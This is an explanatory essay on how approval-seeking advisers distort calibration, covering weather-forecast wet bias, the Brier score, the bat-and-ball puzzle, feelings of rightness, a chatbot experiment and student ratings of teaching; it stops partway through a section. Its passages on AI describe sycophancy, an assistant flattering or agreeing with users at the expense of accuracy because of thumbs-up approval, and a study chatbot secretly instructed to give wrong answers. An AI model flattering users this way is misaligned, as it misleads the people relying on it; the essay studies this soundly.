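# How approval-seeking advisers and systems degrade judgement calibration

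## What calibration is, and why a forecaster might exaggerate the chance of rain

Calibration is how closely the confidence someone states matches how often they are right. Of the things a well-calibrated adviser calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. Calibration matters when people take advice because they usually have to act on the adviser's confidence before they can find out whether it was justified.

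A patient, an investor or a television viewer can tell at once whether advice sounds confident, is easy to follow and fits what they already thought. They find out later, if ever, whether it was accurate. An adviser who depends on their approval therefore has a reason to give advice with these pleasing qualities, whether or not it is accurate. An *approval signal* is any reward that depends on whether the recipient liked the advice, such as a sale, a rating, a click or a thumbs-up.

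Rain forecasts are a good place to start because the forecaster states a number and the outcome is known within days. American forecasters have given the public rain probabilities nationwide since 1965. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) defines this probability as the chance that at least 0.01 inch falls at a given point.

### Checking a forecaster

Judging a forecaster's calibration takes many forecasts, because a single one provides almost no evidence. Rain after a 30% forecast is consistent with good calibration, since it should rain after three in ten such forecasts. A reliability table groups forecasts by their stated probability and compares that probability with how often it rained.

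Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) did this in the table *TWC Southeast* for 365,282 forecasts by The Weather Channel, the American cable network and website, from November 2008 to October 2010. A companion table, *TWC West*, covers another 193,845 forecasts from California and Nevada. Both tables pool forecasts made one to nine days ahead.

| Stated chance of rain | How often it rained, Southeast | How often it rained, West |
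|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7% | 4% |
| 10% | 12% | 11% |
| 20% | 17% | 16% |
| 30% | 32% | 34% |
| 40% | 52% | 48% |
| 50% | 66% | 50% |
| 60% | 48% | 46% |
| 70% | 86% | 79% |
| 80% | 90% | 86% |
| 90% | 93% | 90% |
| 100% | 95% | 97% |

Perfect calibration would put the same number in every column of a row. The low rows come fairly close. The 70% row is too timid, since rain followed much more often than that. And something odd happens in the middle: in the Southeast, a forecast of 50% was a better reason to cancel a picnic than a forecast of 60%. (The company had a policy about the number 50, which comes up below.)

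A forecaster can pass this test while knowing nothing about tomorrow's weather. Suppose it rains on 21% of days in some city, and the forecaster says "21%" every morning. All the forecasts go in one pile, and the stated chance matches how often it rained, so the calibration is perfect. But the forecast is useless to anyone making a decision about Saturday, because it is the same every day. The forecaster lacks sharpness, the willingness to move away from the average towards 0% or 100%. Sharpness alone isn't enough either, since a forecaster could say 0% or 100% every day and often be wrong.

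### The Brier score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced a score that rewards both calibration and informative forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rained and 0 if it stayed dry. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, scored ten real forecasts for days on which it rained three times. The original score counts rain and no-rain separately, so it is twice as large as today's version. On today's scale, the ten forecasts scored 0.095. The best constant forecast, 30% every day, would have scored 0.21.

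Brier's worry was that forecasters play whatever system grades them. They may find it easier to work out which forecast scores well than to work out the weather, and the cure is a score that nobody can improve by "hedging". The squared gap has this property, and the proof is short. Suppose the chance of rain is p and the forecaster says r. The expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

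The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly, whatever p is. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) argues for using proper scores because the probability a forecaster gives should not depend on how the rewards work.

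The score also splits into parts. If x is the overall frequency of rain, f a stated probability and o the frequency of rain in the pile with that label, then

Brier score = x(1 − x) + average of (f − o)² − average of (o − x)².

The first part of the score measures how hard the local weather is to predict. The second is the penalty for miscalibration. The third, called resolution, is the credit for telling wet days from dry ones. A forecaster who says 21% every day gets no penalty and no credit. In practice the credit is far bigger than the penalty, so a forecaster can distort the probabilities quite badly in one part of the range and hardly change the overall score.

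### Overconfidence, and what an adviser can distort

Overconfidence is confidence higher than accuracy warrants, but psychologists have used the word for several errors. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), separate them using a quiz. A student who thinks he got five questions right when he got three has *overestimated* his score. A student who thinks hers is the best in the class, when half the class beat her, has *overplaced* herself. *Overprecision* is being too sure of a belief. When people give ranges they are 90% sure contain figures such as the length of the Nile, the ranges are so narrow that they contain the true figure less than half the time.

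These errors do not necessarily occur together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate how well they did but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate how well they did but believe they did better than others. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so after a hard quiz they guess too high for themselves and higher still for everyone else. Overprecision is the most persistent of the errors. When someone gives a probability of being right on a single question, overprecision and overestimation are the same thing. Most confidence figures in research on advice are such probabilities.

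An adviser can distort the answer ("it will stay dry"), leave the answer alone but distort the confidence stated with it (turning a 5% chance of rain into 20%), or change the client's own confidence. For example, someone planning a picnic may already have a hunch about the weather and a feeling of rightness, the sense that a first answer is correct. If a friend says "great idea, go for it", the picnicker becomes surer, but the friend has made no forecast to record in a reliability table. Detecting this change would require asking the picnicker for a probability before and after the conversation.

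Weather forecasters deal mostly in stated confidence, which makes them the easy case to audit.

### The Weather Channel's 20%

For *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) copied forecasts from the company's website every day for 14 months, from November 2004 to January 2006. They collected about 169,000 forecasts for 42 American cities and compared each with the hourly rain record at a nearby weather station.

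The average same-day forecast gave a 23.2% chance of rain, but it rained 18.0% of the time. Most of the error was in the low forecasts. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. Bad luck cannot explain a gap that large. If the true chance had been 20%, the observed frequency across the 4,930 such forecasts should have fallen between about 18.5% and 21.5% in 99 samples out of 100. This calculation treats the forecasts as independent, which is not true of neighbouring cities and days, but the gap is about ten times the margin. Forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated.

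This miscalibration is closer to underconfidence than overconfidence. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain is claiming to be 80% sure of a dry day, but about 94% of those days were dry.

These forecasts weren't bad overall. The Weather Channel's same-day Brier score was 0.095, 36% better than the 0.148 from forecasting the average frequency of rain every day, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones. The 20% forecasts made up 28% of same-day forecasts, but their miscalibration added only about 0.006 to the score, so a company watching its overall score could easily have missed it.

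The usual contrast is with the National Weather Service, the government agency. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from American programmes that forecasters can produce reliable probabilities, so the job does not force them to overstate the chance of rain. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), a much larger study, checked almost 13 million forecasts from 734 weather stations and found the agency less well calibrated than its reputation suggests. Most of its probabilities failed a strict test of calibration, though 20% and 30% came very close for the next day. On average, the agency slightly understated the chance of rain. In the warm half of the year, its next-day forecasts averaged 18.9%, but it rained 22.0% of the time. Part of that gap arises because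 the agency did not display 0% and rarely displayed 10%, and the study counted every blank as 0%.

The agency's forecasts still showed more skill. Its next-day forecasts improved on the seasonal average by 47% in the cool months and 36% in the warm ones, compared with 42% and 33% for The Weather Channel. In an earlier study, *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997) compared about a year of forecasts from the agency and the main media outlets in Oklahoma City and found no simple answer to which was best.

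### Were they avoiding angry viewers?

The well-known explanation for why forecasters exaggerate the chance of rain comes from Nate Silver, the statistician famous for election forecasts, in his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*. A passage that a reader posted on Econlib calls most commercial forecasts biased, "and probably deliberately so", and says the bias gets worse as a forecast gets closer to the consumer. According to Gizmodo's *Why do we force weather forecasters to lie to us*, people forgive a forecaster who predicts rain on a day that turns out fine, but curse one who fails to warn them of rain that ruins their picnic. So the company raises a 10% chance to 20% but leaves high numbers such as 75% unchanged, because people already take them seriously.

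Graph Paper Diaries' *The Signal and the Noise Chapter 4* (2016), a blog summary of the book, gives figures for the other end of the scale, when forecasters gave a 100% chance of rain. It rained 98% of the time when the National Weather Service made that forecast, 92% when The Weather Channel did, and 68% when a local television station did.

This apparent agreement is largely one account repeated in several places. ForecastWatch's *Best Sellers* (2019) also says that viewers mind unexpected rain more, but ForecastWatch is the firm of Eric Floehr, who gave Silver the analysis and co-wrote the 2011 study. His numbers are good evidence that the bias existed, but much weaker evidence of why.

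Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with a meteorologist at The Weather Channel, suspect the company's software and never mention annoyed viewers. Forecasters there changed the description of the weather, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than typing in probabilities. A program then made the smallest set of changes to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. Any chance of rain up to 29% counted as a dry forecast, so the program seems to have treated 5% and 20% as nearly the same, and nobody had a reason to correct one to the other.

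Some of the evidence fits both explanations. The same-day bias was three times as large in the warm months (8.6 percentage points) as in the cool ones (2.9). The warm months are when people have picnics, and also when forecasters presumably do most of their editing for isolated thunder.

Other evidence weakens the explanation that forecasters exaggerate the chance of rain to please viewers. Human forecasters rarely adjusted forecasts for more than six days ahead, yet the eight-day forecasts, which came straight from the computer, gave as high a chance of rain as the same-day ones, averaging 26.5% when it rained 21.3% of the time. The seven-day forecasts came from the same system and slightly understated the chance of rain, which counts against the idea that the company tuned its computer to please the public. The next-day bias had also roughly halved by 2008–10, from 3.4 percentage points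 to a little under 2, and nobody has suggested that viewers became more forgiving. Forecasts also overstated rain before weather websites existed. In a table of 85 forecasts that Brier published in 1950, it rained only about half the time when the forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more.

The Weather Channel also avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain, and there is much better evidence that its audience was the reason. Bickel and colleagues report that the company did this intentionally because it believed people would take 50% as an admission that the forecaster didn't know. Anyone who reads it that way is mistaken, since 50% is more than twice the usual chance of rain and is therefore informative. In the 2004–06 data, the eight-day forecast was 60% on 4,082 occasions and 50% on 95. The 60% forecasts therefore included many long-range ones that should have been much lower, which is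 why rain in the Southeast was less frequent after a forecast of 60% than after one of 50%. The company gave up accuracy to sound as if it knew, and Bickel and colleagues state plainly that the policy made the forecasts worse.

Public employees also think about their audience. *Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974) reports a survey that 689 National Weather Service forecasters completed in 1972. About half said that their impression of how the public interprets forecasts influenced them. Some moved their probabilities towards 0% or 100%, and others moved theirs towards the long-run average. These forecasters had no advertisers to please, so an audience can influence forecasts even without a commercial motive. But neither adjustment amounts to a general tendency to exaggerate the chance of rain.

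The wet bias was real, at least in 2004–06, and a wish to avoid complaints plausibly caused some of it. The claim that this was *the* cause rests on what people in the weather business say, and the measurements do not distinguish it from other possible causes.

### What an annoyed audience rewards

The following model illustrates how such an audience would affect an honest forecaster's numbers. It is invented and does not come from any of these studies.

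Let p be the true chance of rain and r the chance the forecaster announces. If it rains, viewers are annoyed in proportion to (1 − r)², with weight a. If it stays dry, they are annoyed in proportion to r², with weight b. The expected annoyance is

a·p·(1 − r)² + b·(1 − p)·r².

To find the report that annoys people least, set the derivative with respect to r to zero. This gives b(1 − p)r = ap(1 − r), and so

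r = ap / (ap + b(1 − p)).

If viewers mind both errors equally, a = b, the formula reduces to r = p and the forecaster reports the true chance. Annoyance is then equivalent to the Brier score. If unexpected rain bothers viewers four times as much as the opposite error, a = 4 and b = 1. A forecaster who knows the true chance is 5% then minimises annoyance by reporting 0.20/1.15, or about 17%.

That is close to The Weather Channel's results for 20% forecasts, but the model also multiplies the true odds of rain by a/b everywhere else on the scale. Turning 5.5% into 20% takes a ratio of about 4.3, and the same ratio would turn a true 40% into 74%. Bickel and Kim found nothing like that, as it rained about as often as forecast when the stated chance was between 40% and 90%. For annoyance to explain the pattern, viewers would have to hold a grudge only when the forecast had sounded dry. They may,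 but that is an extra assumption, and the software explanation accounts for the cut-off near 30% without it.

Getting soaked is worse than carrying an umbrella for nothing, but viewers can allow for this themselves, so a forecaster doesn't need to exaggerate the chance of rain to protect them. Someone who minds a soaking ten times as much as carrying the umbrella should take it whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. If the chance is 5%, that person should leave it at home, but will take it if the forecaster says 17%. The dislike of getting wet is then counted twice, once by the forecaster and once by the viewer. A viewer who knew the forecaster's formula could recover the 5%, but, as Bickel and colleagues note, few people would know how to correct a forecast.

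The general problem is that approval depends directly on the announced number, r, while p affects it only through how often it rains. Brier showed that this is enough to keep a forecaster honest if the audience reacts in the right way. But the audience's feelings set a and b, and there is no reason for the two to be equal.

The problem gets worse when the reward arrives before the outcome. A weather forecast is soon checked against the weather, but a salesman gets his commission, and a consultant a good review, before anyone learns whether the advice was right. The reward then depends on r alone, not p, so the adviser does best by saying whatever the client most likes hearing, whether the true chance is 5% or 95%. Users often give a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up before they know whether it is right, which is one reason to expect sycophancy, an AI assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter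 the user at the expense of accuracy.

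## The bat-and-ball problem: how a wrong answer comes to feel right

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. What is the price of the ball?

Almost everyone thinks of 10 cents first. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs b dollars, the bat costs b + 1, so 2b + 1 = 1.10 and the ball costs 5 cents.

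The decision researcher Shane Frederick gave this puzzle to university students, and many answered 10 cents. Daniel Kahneman's Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (2002), reports that 47 of the 93 students at Princeton and 164 of the 293 at Michigan got it wrong. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives error rates ranging from about 50% at the most selective American universities to 90% at somewhat less selective ones.

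Someone solving the bat-and-ball problem has everything needed to check the answer on the spot, unlike most people taking advice. This makes the problem useful for studying why people don't check.

### An easier question

The usual explanation comes from dual-process theories, which divide thinking into fast, effortless processes (System 1) and slow, effortful ones (System 2). Noticing that a friend on the phone sounds tired is an example of System 1, while multiplying 17 by 24 or filling in a tax form is System 2. The labels stand for kinds of process, though Kahneman admits to writing as if they were two people in the head.

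On this account, 10 cents comes to mind because $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents, and 10 cents is about the right size for the answer. Checking it takes deliberate effort, and Kahneman thinks people usually check very little. For someone to get the problem wrong, a bad answer has to occur to them and they have to accept it.

In *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), Kahneman and Frederick also propose that bad answers come from *attribute substitution*, in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier, related one, usually without noticing. For instance, someone asked what share of long-distance relationships end within a year may answer according to how easily examples of quick break-ups come to mind.

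The bat-and-ball problem is an example of substitution if people treat "costs $1 more than the ball" as "costs $1". Ten cents is the right answer to that easier problem. But Kahneman's lecture uses the bat-and-ball problem mainly to show how little people check their answers. An experiment about a fictional graduate student called Tom W. is better evidence for substitution.

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky wrote a sketch of a student called Tom, who was intelligent, tidy, rather dull, fond of corny puns and not very interested in other people. They designed it so that Tom resembled students in small fields more than those in large ones. One group of participants ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each, and another group estimated how many students each field had. The correlation between resemblance and estimated size was −0.65. A third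 group, graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how *likely* Tom was to be studying them. The experimenters told them that the sketch came from unreliable tests taken in high school, so they should have ignored most of it and favoured the large fields. Instead, their ranking matched the resemblance ranking almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97.

The students seem to have understood that they were being asked about probability, but answered a question about similarity instead. Kahneman accepts that people sometimes reinterpret a question, but it is hard to believe that psychology graduates, who knew what a probability was, took "likely" to mean "similar".

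If the theory is right, it probably applies to advice as well. Instead of judging how likely an adviser is to be right, which is hard, people may ask the easier questions of whether the adviser sounds sure and whether the advice matches what they already thought. An adviser who wants approval can make sure the answer to both is yes. Kahneman and Klein describe how this might happen without any dishonesty. People's confidence often depends much more on how consistent their evidence is than on how good it is, so flimsy but repetitive evidence makes them overconfident. They then state their conclusions too assertively, and others believe them more than they should.

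### Two answers to every problem

Attribute substitution explains why a wrong answer occurs to people, but not why they keep it. Valerie Thompson, a psychologist at the University of Saskatchewan, proposed that a first answer comes with a feeling of rightness, and that people use this feeling to decide whether to think further. To test this, Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook developed the two-response procedure in experiments published in 2011.

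The participant reads a reasoning problem and gives the first answer that comes to mind. The experimenters often set a tight deadline, or make the participant remember something else at the same time, to limit deliberation. They usually also ask the participant to confirm that this was the first answer. Next, the participant rates how right the answer feels. The participant then sees the problem again, with no time limit, and gives a final answer. The experimenters record how long this rethinking takes and whether the answer changes. According to Ackerman and Thompson's review *Meta-Reasoning* (2017), there is good evidence that giving a quick answer first does not alter the final one.

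One of the tasks was a base-rate problem. Suppose a room contains 995 accountants and 5 actors, and someone picked at random loves parties and loud shirts. The description suggests an actor, but based on the numbers alone, the person is far more likely to be an accountant. In other versions, the description fits the more common profession.

*Fluency and Feeling of Rightness* (Wang and Thompson, 2019) summarises experiments in which people answered more slowly, felt less sure, spent longer rethinking and changed their answers more often when the description and the numbers conflicted. The experimenters also split each person's answers at that person's median response time, and the faster half felt more right. Strong feelings of rightness also went with shorter rethinking and unchanged answers in several other kinds of problem, including syllogisms (deciding whether a conclusion follows from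 two premises).

In the syllogisms, a shortcut can make a conclusion feel right when it isn't. If one premise begins with "all" and the other with "some", people tend to accept a conclusion that begins with "some", whether or not it follows. Thompson and colleagues found that people judged conclusions that fit this shortcut faster, felt more certain about them and reconsidered them less, regardless of whether the conclusions were valid.

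People understandably rely on a feeling to decide whether an answer needs checking, because the only way to know for certain is to check it, which is the effort they hoped to avoid. Ackerman and Thompson compare the process to a thermostat, which turns the heating on or off according to the temperature it measures. A faulty sensor can make a thermostat switch the heating off while the room is still cold, and a misleading feeling can similarly lead people to leave a wrong answer unchecked.

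### What the feeling measures

The main cue seems to be *fluency*, the ease with which something is read, recalled or understood. An answer that comes quickly feels right.

Most of the evidence for this is correlational, and speed could reflect how easy a problem is. But Topolinski and Reber manipulated speed directly, in an experiment that Ackerman and Thompson describe. They showed people an anagram, an equation or a word puzzle, followed by a proposed solution, and asked whether the solution was correct. The delay before the solution appeared gave no information about whether it was correct, but people were more likely to say yes after 50 milliseconds than after 150 or 300, even when the solution was wrong.

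The feeling of rightness apparently depends on how fast the answer comes to mind. In *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023) changed how long it took participants to enter an answer they had already thought of, and found no effect on the feeling or on how much participants reconsidered.

Fluency can also mislead. People judge HIWEN, a pronounceable anagram of "whine", to be easier than HNWEI, but it is harder to solve. Familiar subject matter makes people more confident in their reasoning, but it can make that reasoning worse because they bring in what they already believe. In a book chapter also called *Meta-Reasoning* (2017), Ackerman and Thompson report that the correlation between confidence and accuracy is modest on simple tasks and may be zero on hard ones.

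Not every kind of ease has this effect. An early study suggested that printing a problem in a hard-to-read font makes people think harder and do better. Later studies found that the font affected neither how hard the problems seemed nor how hard they were. So this research doesn't show that an adviser can make any client careless just by writing clearly.

There is also some doubt about whether the feeling itself stops people from checking. In the original experiments, everything that strengthened the feeling also made answers come faster, so either the feeling or the speed could have been responsible. Wang and Thompson tried to separate the two. In the main experiments, participants solved 32 syllogisms. After each one, they saw a question containing an irrelevant number, either high (80% or 90%) or low (10% or 20%). They then rated how right their answer to the syllogism felt and said whether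 they wanted to try it again.

The high numbers made people feel more right, but no less keen to try again. People's original speed predicted both the feeling and the wish to retry, which suggests that fluency drives both, and that the feeling may reflect fluency more than it controls the decision to retry. The evidence is limited, since each experiment had only 64 participants and nobody had the chance to solve a problem again. In a memory experiment by Yang, Sun and Shanks, by contrast, high numbers made people more confident that they would remember a pair of words and less inclined to study it again.

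When a friend says "great idea", the person has already had the idea, so the praise cannot affect how quickly it came to mind. Praise is therefore more like Wang and Thompson's irrelevant number than like a fluent answer. It might make people more confident without making them less willing to reconsider, which would be a smaller problem than the thermostat comparison implies. These experiments used numbers, not praise, so they don't settle whether praise has this effect.

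People may also fail to check because they don't much care about the answer, so even a weak feeling of rightness is enough. A student with no stake in the price of an imaginary ball may reasonably settle for 10 cents. Ackerman and Thompson note that people lower their standards as they spend longer on a problem, and sometimes give answers they think have only a 20% chance of being right, even when they could say "I don't know". Giving such answers lowers their accuracy but doesn't make them overconfident.

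### Are there really two systems?

Many psychologists doubt that thinking divides into two systems. In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), Melnikoff and Bargh object that the features supposed to define each system do not always occur together. A practised typist types quickly and with little effort, which fits System 1, but also types on purpose and can stop at any time, which fits System 2. If they are right, knowing that a thought was fast doesn't establish that it was also involuntary or biased. Kahneman keeps the two labels but concedes part of this, since he calls the ease with which thoughts come to mind a continuum, not a dichotomy.

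*Fast Logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) reports four experiments with the two-response procedure in which people often gave the logical answer straight away. This challenges the traditional account, in which the fast answer is biased and people reach the logical one only by slowly correcting it. People often keep their first answer, so those who end up right were often right from the start, which Ackerman and Thompson call one of the most surprising findings of such research. A student who answers 5 cents may never have had to correct an initial answer of 10 cents.

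Some people may have better intuitions. *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (Thompson and colleagues, 2018) found that when statistics and stereotypes conflicted, people with high cognitive ability were better at judging by the statistics than by the stereotype, while people with low ability showed the reverse pattern. This held regardless of the deadline.

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that the traditional account also has trouble explaining how people switch from intuition to deliberation. If only slow thinking can produce the logical answer, then someone who thinks "10 cents" has no competing answer in mind, and so no reason to start thinking slowly. De Neys concludes that some fast thoughts must already be logical.

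There is evidence that people sense the conflict. Thompson and Johnson (2014), in *Conflict, metacognition, and analytic thinking*, gave 103 people four kinds of problem and found weaker feelings of rightness when a problem suggested two conflicting answers. This held equally for people with low and high cognitive ability. The bat-and-ball problem is one of these, so ten cents feels right, but typically less right than the answer to an ordinary sum. People who accept it may have ignored a faint doubt.

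The feeling of rightness matters despite these objections. Some psychologists think fast and slow answers come from different systems, some think they come from one system working for different lengths of time, and others think that logical and belief-based processes run in parallel. Ackerman and Thompson point out that every theory has to explain why people keep some first answers and reconsider others. The two-response experiments address that question directly, and their results would stand even if psychologists abandoned the distinction between System 1 and System 2.

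### When a hunch is worth trusting

Intuition works very well most of the time. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied firefighters, found that experienced commanders rarely compare options. They think of one plan, imagine carrying it out and go ahead if it seems to work. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could recognise that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they could not explain how.

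As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would turn out. Reports from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He named this the illusion of validity.

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* together, but they mostly agreed. They concluded that an intuition is likely to be accurate under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had a good opportunity to learn them. Learning the cues takes feedback, which Larrick and Feiler (2015) say in *Expertise in Decision Making* must be immediate and accurate.

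A regular environment can still involve luck. Poker is regular because skilled players make better bets, even though they lose plenty of hands. Stock picking and long-range political forecasting are not regular. Any public information that predicted a share price would already be in the price, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

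People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his hunches kept coming true.

The same professional can be an expert at one task and not at another. Weather forecasters predict everyday rain and temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein think this unevenness is typical, and people can't detect it by introspection, because a hunch based on ten thousand cases feels the same as one based on nothing. They recommend ignoring how confident the expert feels and asking whether the task is predictable and what chance the expert has had to learn it.

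By this test, many advisers who depend on approval have excellent conditions for learning how to please people. A salesman sees within seconds whether a client is pleased, hundreds of times a year, but may wait ten years to learn whether the advice was good, and by then many other things have affected the result. He would probably develop real skill at telling what clients want to hear, and mistake some of it for skill at giving advice. Kahneman and Klein did not test this, but it follows fairly directly from their conditions.

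### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

People can now ask a chatbot about the bat-and-ball problem. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments at the Wharton School, with a total of 1,372 participants, on how this affects people's accuracy and confidence.

Every participant answered seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone. Another 238 had a chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o) on the same screen, which they could use as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short, confident explanation each time.

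People opened the chatbot on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they accepted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. The third experiment repeated the test, but paid some participants for correct answers and gave them immediate feedback on each answer. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Experiment | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
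|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, without pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, with pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, a correct chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points, and a faulty one lowered it by about 14 (15 in the abstract). These figures include puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot, so the effect was presumably larger when they did.

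Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the chatbot's answer with little scrutiny. It was more common among people who trusted AI and less common among those who scored well on a short intelligence test. Pay and feedback roughly doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers, from 20.0% to 42.3%. But they also made people much better at solving the puzzles alone, so a wrong chatbot still cost them about 19 points, compared with 12 for people without pay or feedback. (The figures for working alone come from one puzzle per person, so the difference between those two costs may be chance.)

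Having the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, their average confidence in their answers was 65.3 out of 100 without it and 77.0 with it. Their confidence did not fall significantly when they happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot. Some of the extra confidence was justified, because when the chatbot was right about half the time, people who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% without it. But confidence rose more than accuracy, so the gap between them grew from roughly 20 points to 26. This is only a rough measure of calibration, because people gave one overall rating instead of a probability for each answer.

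In the third experiment, participants did rate their confidence after every puzzle. Average confidence was 82.2 with the chatbot available and 77.5 without it, and was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. People were still more likely to be right when they felt surer.

"Surrender" may be too harsh a word in some of these cases. The faulty chatbot answered 10 cents, the same wrong answer that most people are tempted to give. More than half of the answers were wrong when people worked alone, so many of those who "followed" the chatbot would have given the same answer without it. The drop in accuracy is therefore a better measure of the harm than the share of wrong answers that people accepted.

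Relying on the chatbot was also a reasonable policy. Suppose it is right with probability q, and people use it as they did in the first experiment. Their expected accuracy, in percent, is then 71.0q + 31.5(1 − q), which is higher than the 45.8% they scored alone whenever q is above about 0.36. A chatbot could therefore be wrong on more than 60% of these puzzles and still improve people's accuracy. Real chatbots do far better than that on puzzles of this kind, and Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a better reasoner can be best. However, people lacked a way to tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

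Shaw and Nave present their results as evidence for a "System 3", artificial thinking that takes place outside the brain. Readers who doubt the two-system theory will probably doubt this addition to it, but the accuracy figures don't depend on either. The chatbot always sounded confident, so the experiments can't separate the effect of its answers from the effect of its tone. Some of its influence may have come from the confidence heuristic, the habit of taking an adviser's confidence as a sign of knowledge.

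Most importantly for the study of approval, this chatbot was faulty rather than sycophantic. Its instructions fixed the answer before the user typed anything, regardless of whether the user would like it. If a user had already worked out that the ball costs 5 cents, the faulty chatbot would still say 10 cents, while a sycophantic one would agree with 5. Both would say 10 cents to a user who already believed that answer.

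The 14-point loss therefore came from people who would otherwise have been right, and a pure flatterer would have agreed with most of them. On puzzles like these, flattery might hardly change accuracy. It would instead affect confidence, and it would do the most harm to people whose first answer was wrong but who might have caught the mistake. Measuring that would require recording each person's answer and feeling of rightness before the chatbot replied, as in the two-response experiments, but Shaw and Nave did not do this.

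## Teachers and doctors rated by students and patients

Nearly all North American universities ask students to rate their teachers, and many use the ratings to decide who gets hired, promoted or paid more. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) found in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* that students felt they had learned more from the teaching method that led to lower test scores.

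The experiment included 149 students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the twelfth week of term, the researchers split each course at random into two groups for two classes. One group had an active class on static equilibrium (the forces on objects that stay still) and then a lecture on fluids. The other had a lecture on static equilibrium and then an active class on fluids. Every student experienced both methods, and both instructors taught both ways.

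In the lecture, the instructor explained the material as fluently as possible and solved the example problems while students copied down the answers. In the active class, students first tried the same problems in small groups, with the instructor walking around to help, and then saw the same solutions. Both classes used the same slides and handouts. After each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". They then took a 12-question test written by a researcher who had not seen the course materials.

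Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active class than after the lecture, but their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average student in the active class scored higher than about 68% of those in the lecture, but had a weaker feeling of learning than about 71% of them.

Students in both classes thought they had learned something, but their sense of learning was higher with the method that taught them less. That is enough to mislead a student choosing a course or a dean choosing whom to promote. These ratings don't strictly measure calibration, because nobody predicted a test score.

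### Why the lecture felt better

Deslauriers and colleagues attribute students' misjudgement of their own learning to fluency. A smooth lecture is easy to follow, so students think they are learning. Struggling with a problem feels like failing to learn, even when it teaches them. In interviews with 17 of the students, 15 called the active classes disjointed and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion, but none complained about group work. All but one found the lecture easier to follow and more enjoyable.

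Because assignment was random, the teaching method clearly caused both the higher scores and the weaker feeling of learning. The evidence that fluency explains the feeling is weaker. Students who agreed that "the instructor was effective at teaching" felt they had learned more, and once the analysis controlled for this answer, the type of class no longer predicted how much students felt they had learned. The researchers treat the question as a measure of fluency because students said they took it to mean clear, organised and smooth teaching. But students who feel they learned a lot will probably call the teacher effective whatever gave them that feeling.

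An earlier experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, which Deslauriers and colleagues describe, was better controlled because it changed only the delivery. Students watched a five-minute video of a lecturer who either spoke fluently or mumbled and avoided eye contact. They thought they would remember less from the poor speaker, but they remembered just as much.

In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a similar randomised trial, medical students felt they had learned *more* in the active sessions. These students already had a degree and a year of medical school, so they may have been better judges of their own learning. The Harvard results fit this idea, since students who already knew more physics had a sense of their learning that matched their test scores more closely. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning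 instruction* found the Harvard pattern in ordinary courses, where 77% of students in classes with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5% in classes with a lot of it. However, those students weren't randomly assigned, so the courses may have differed in other ways.

### Telling students about the gap

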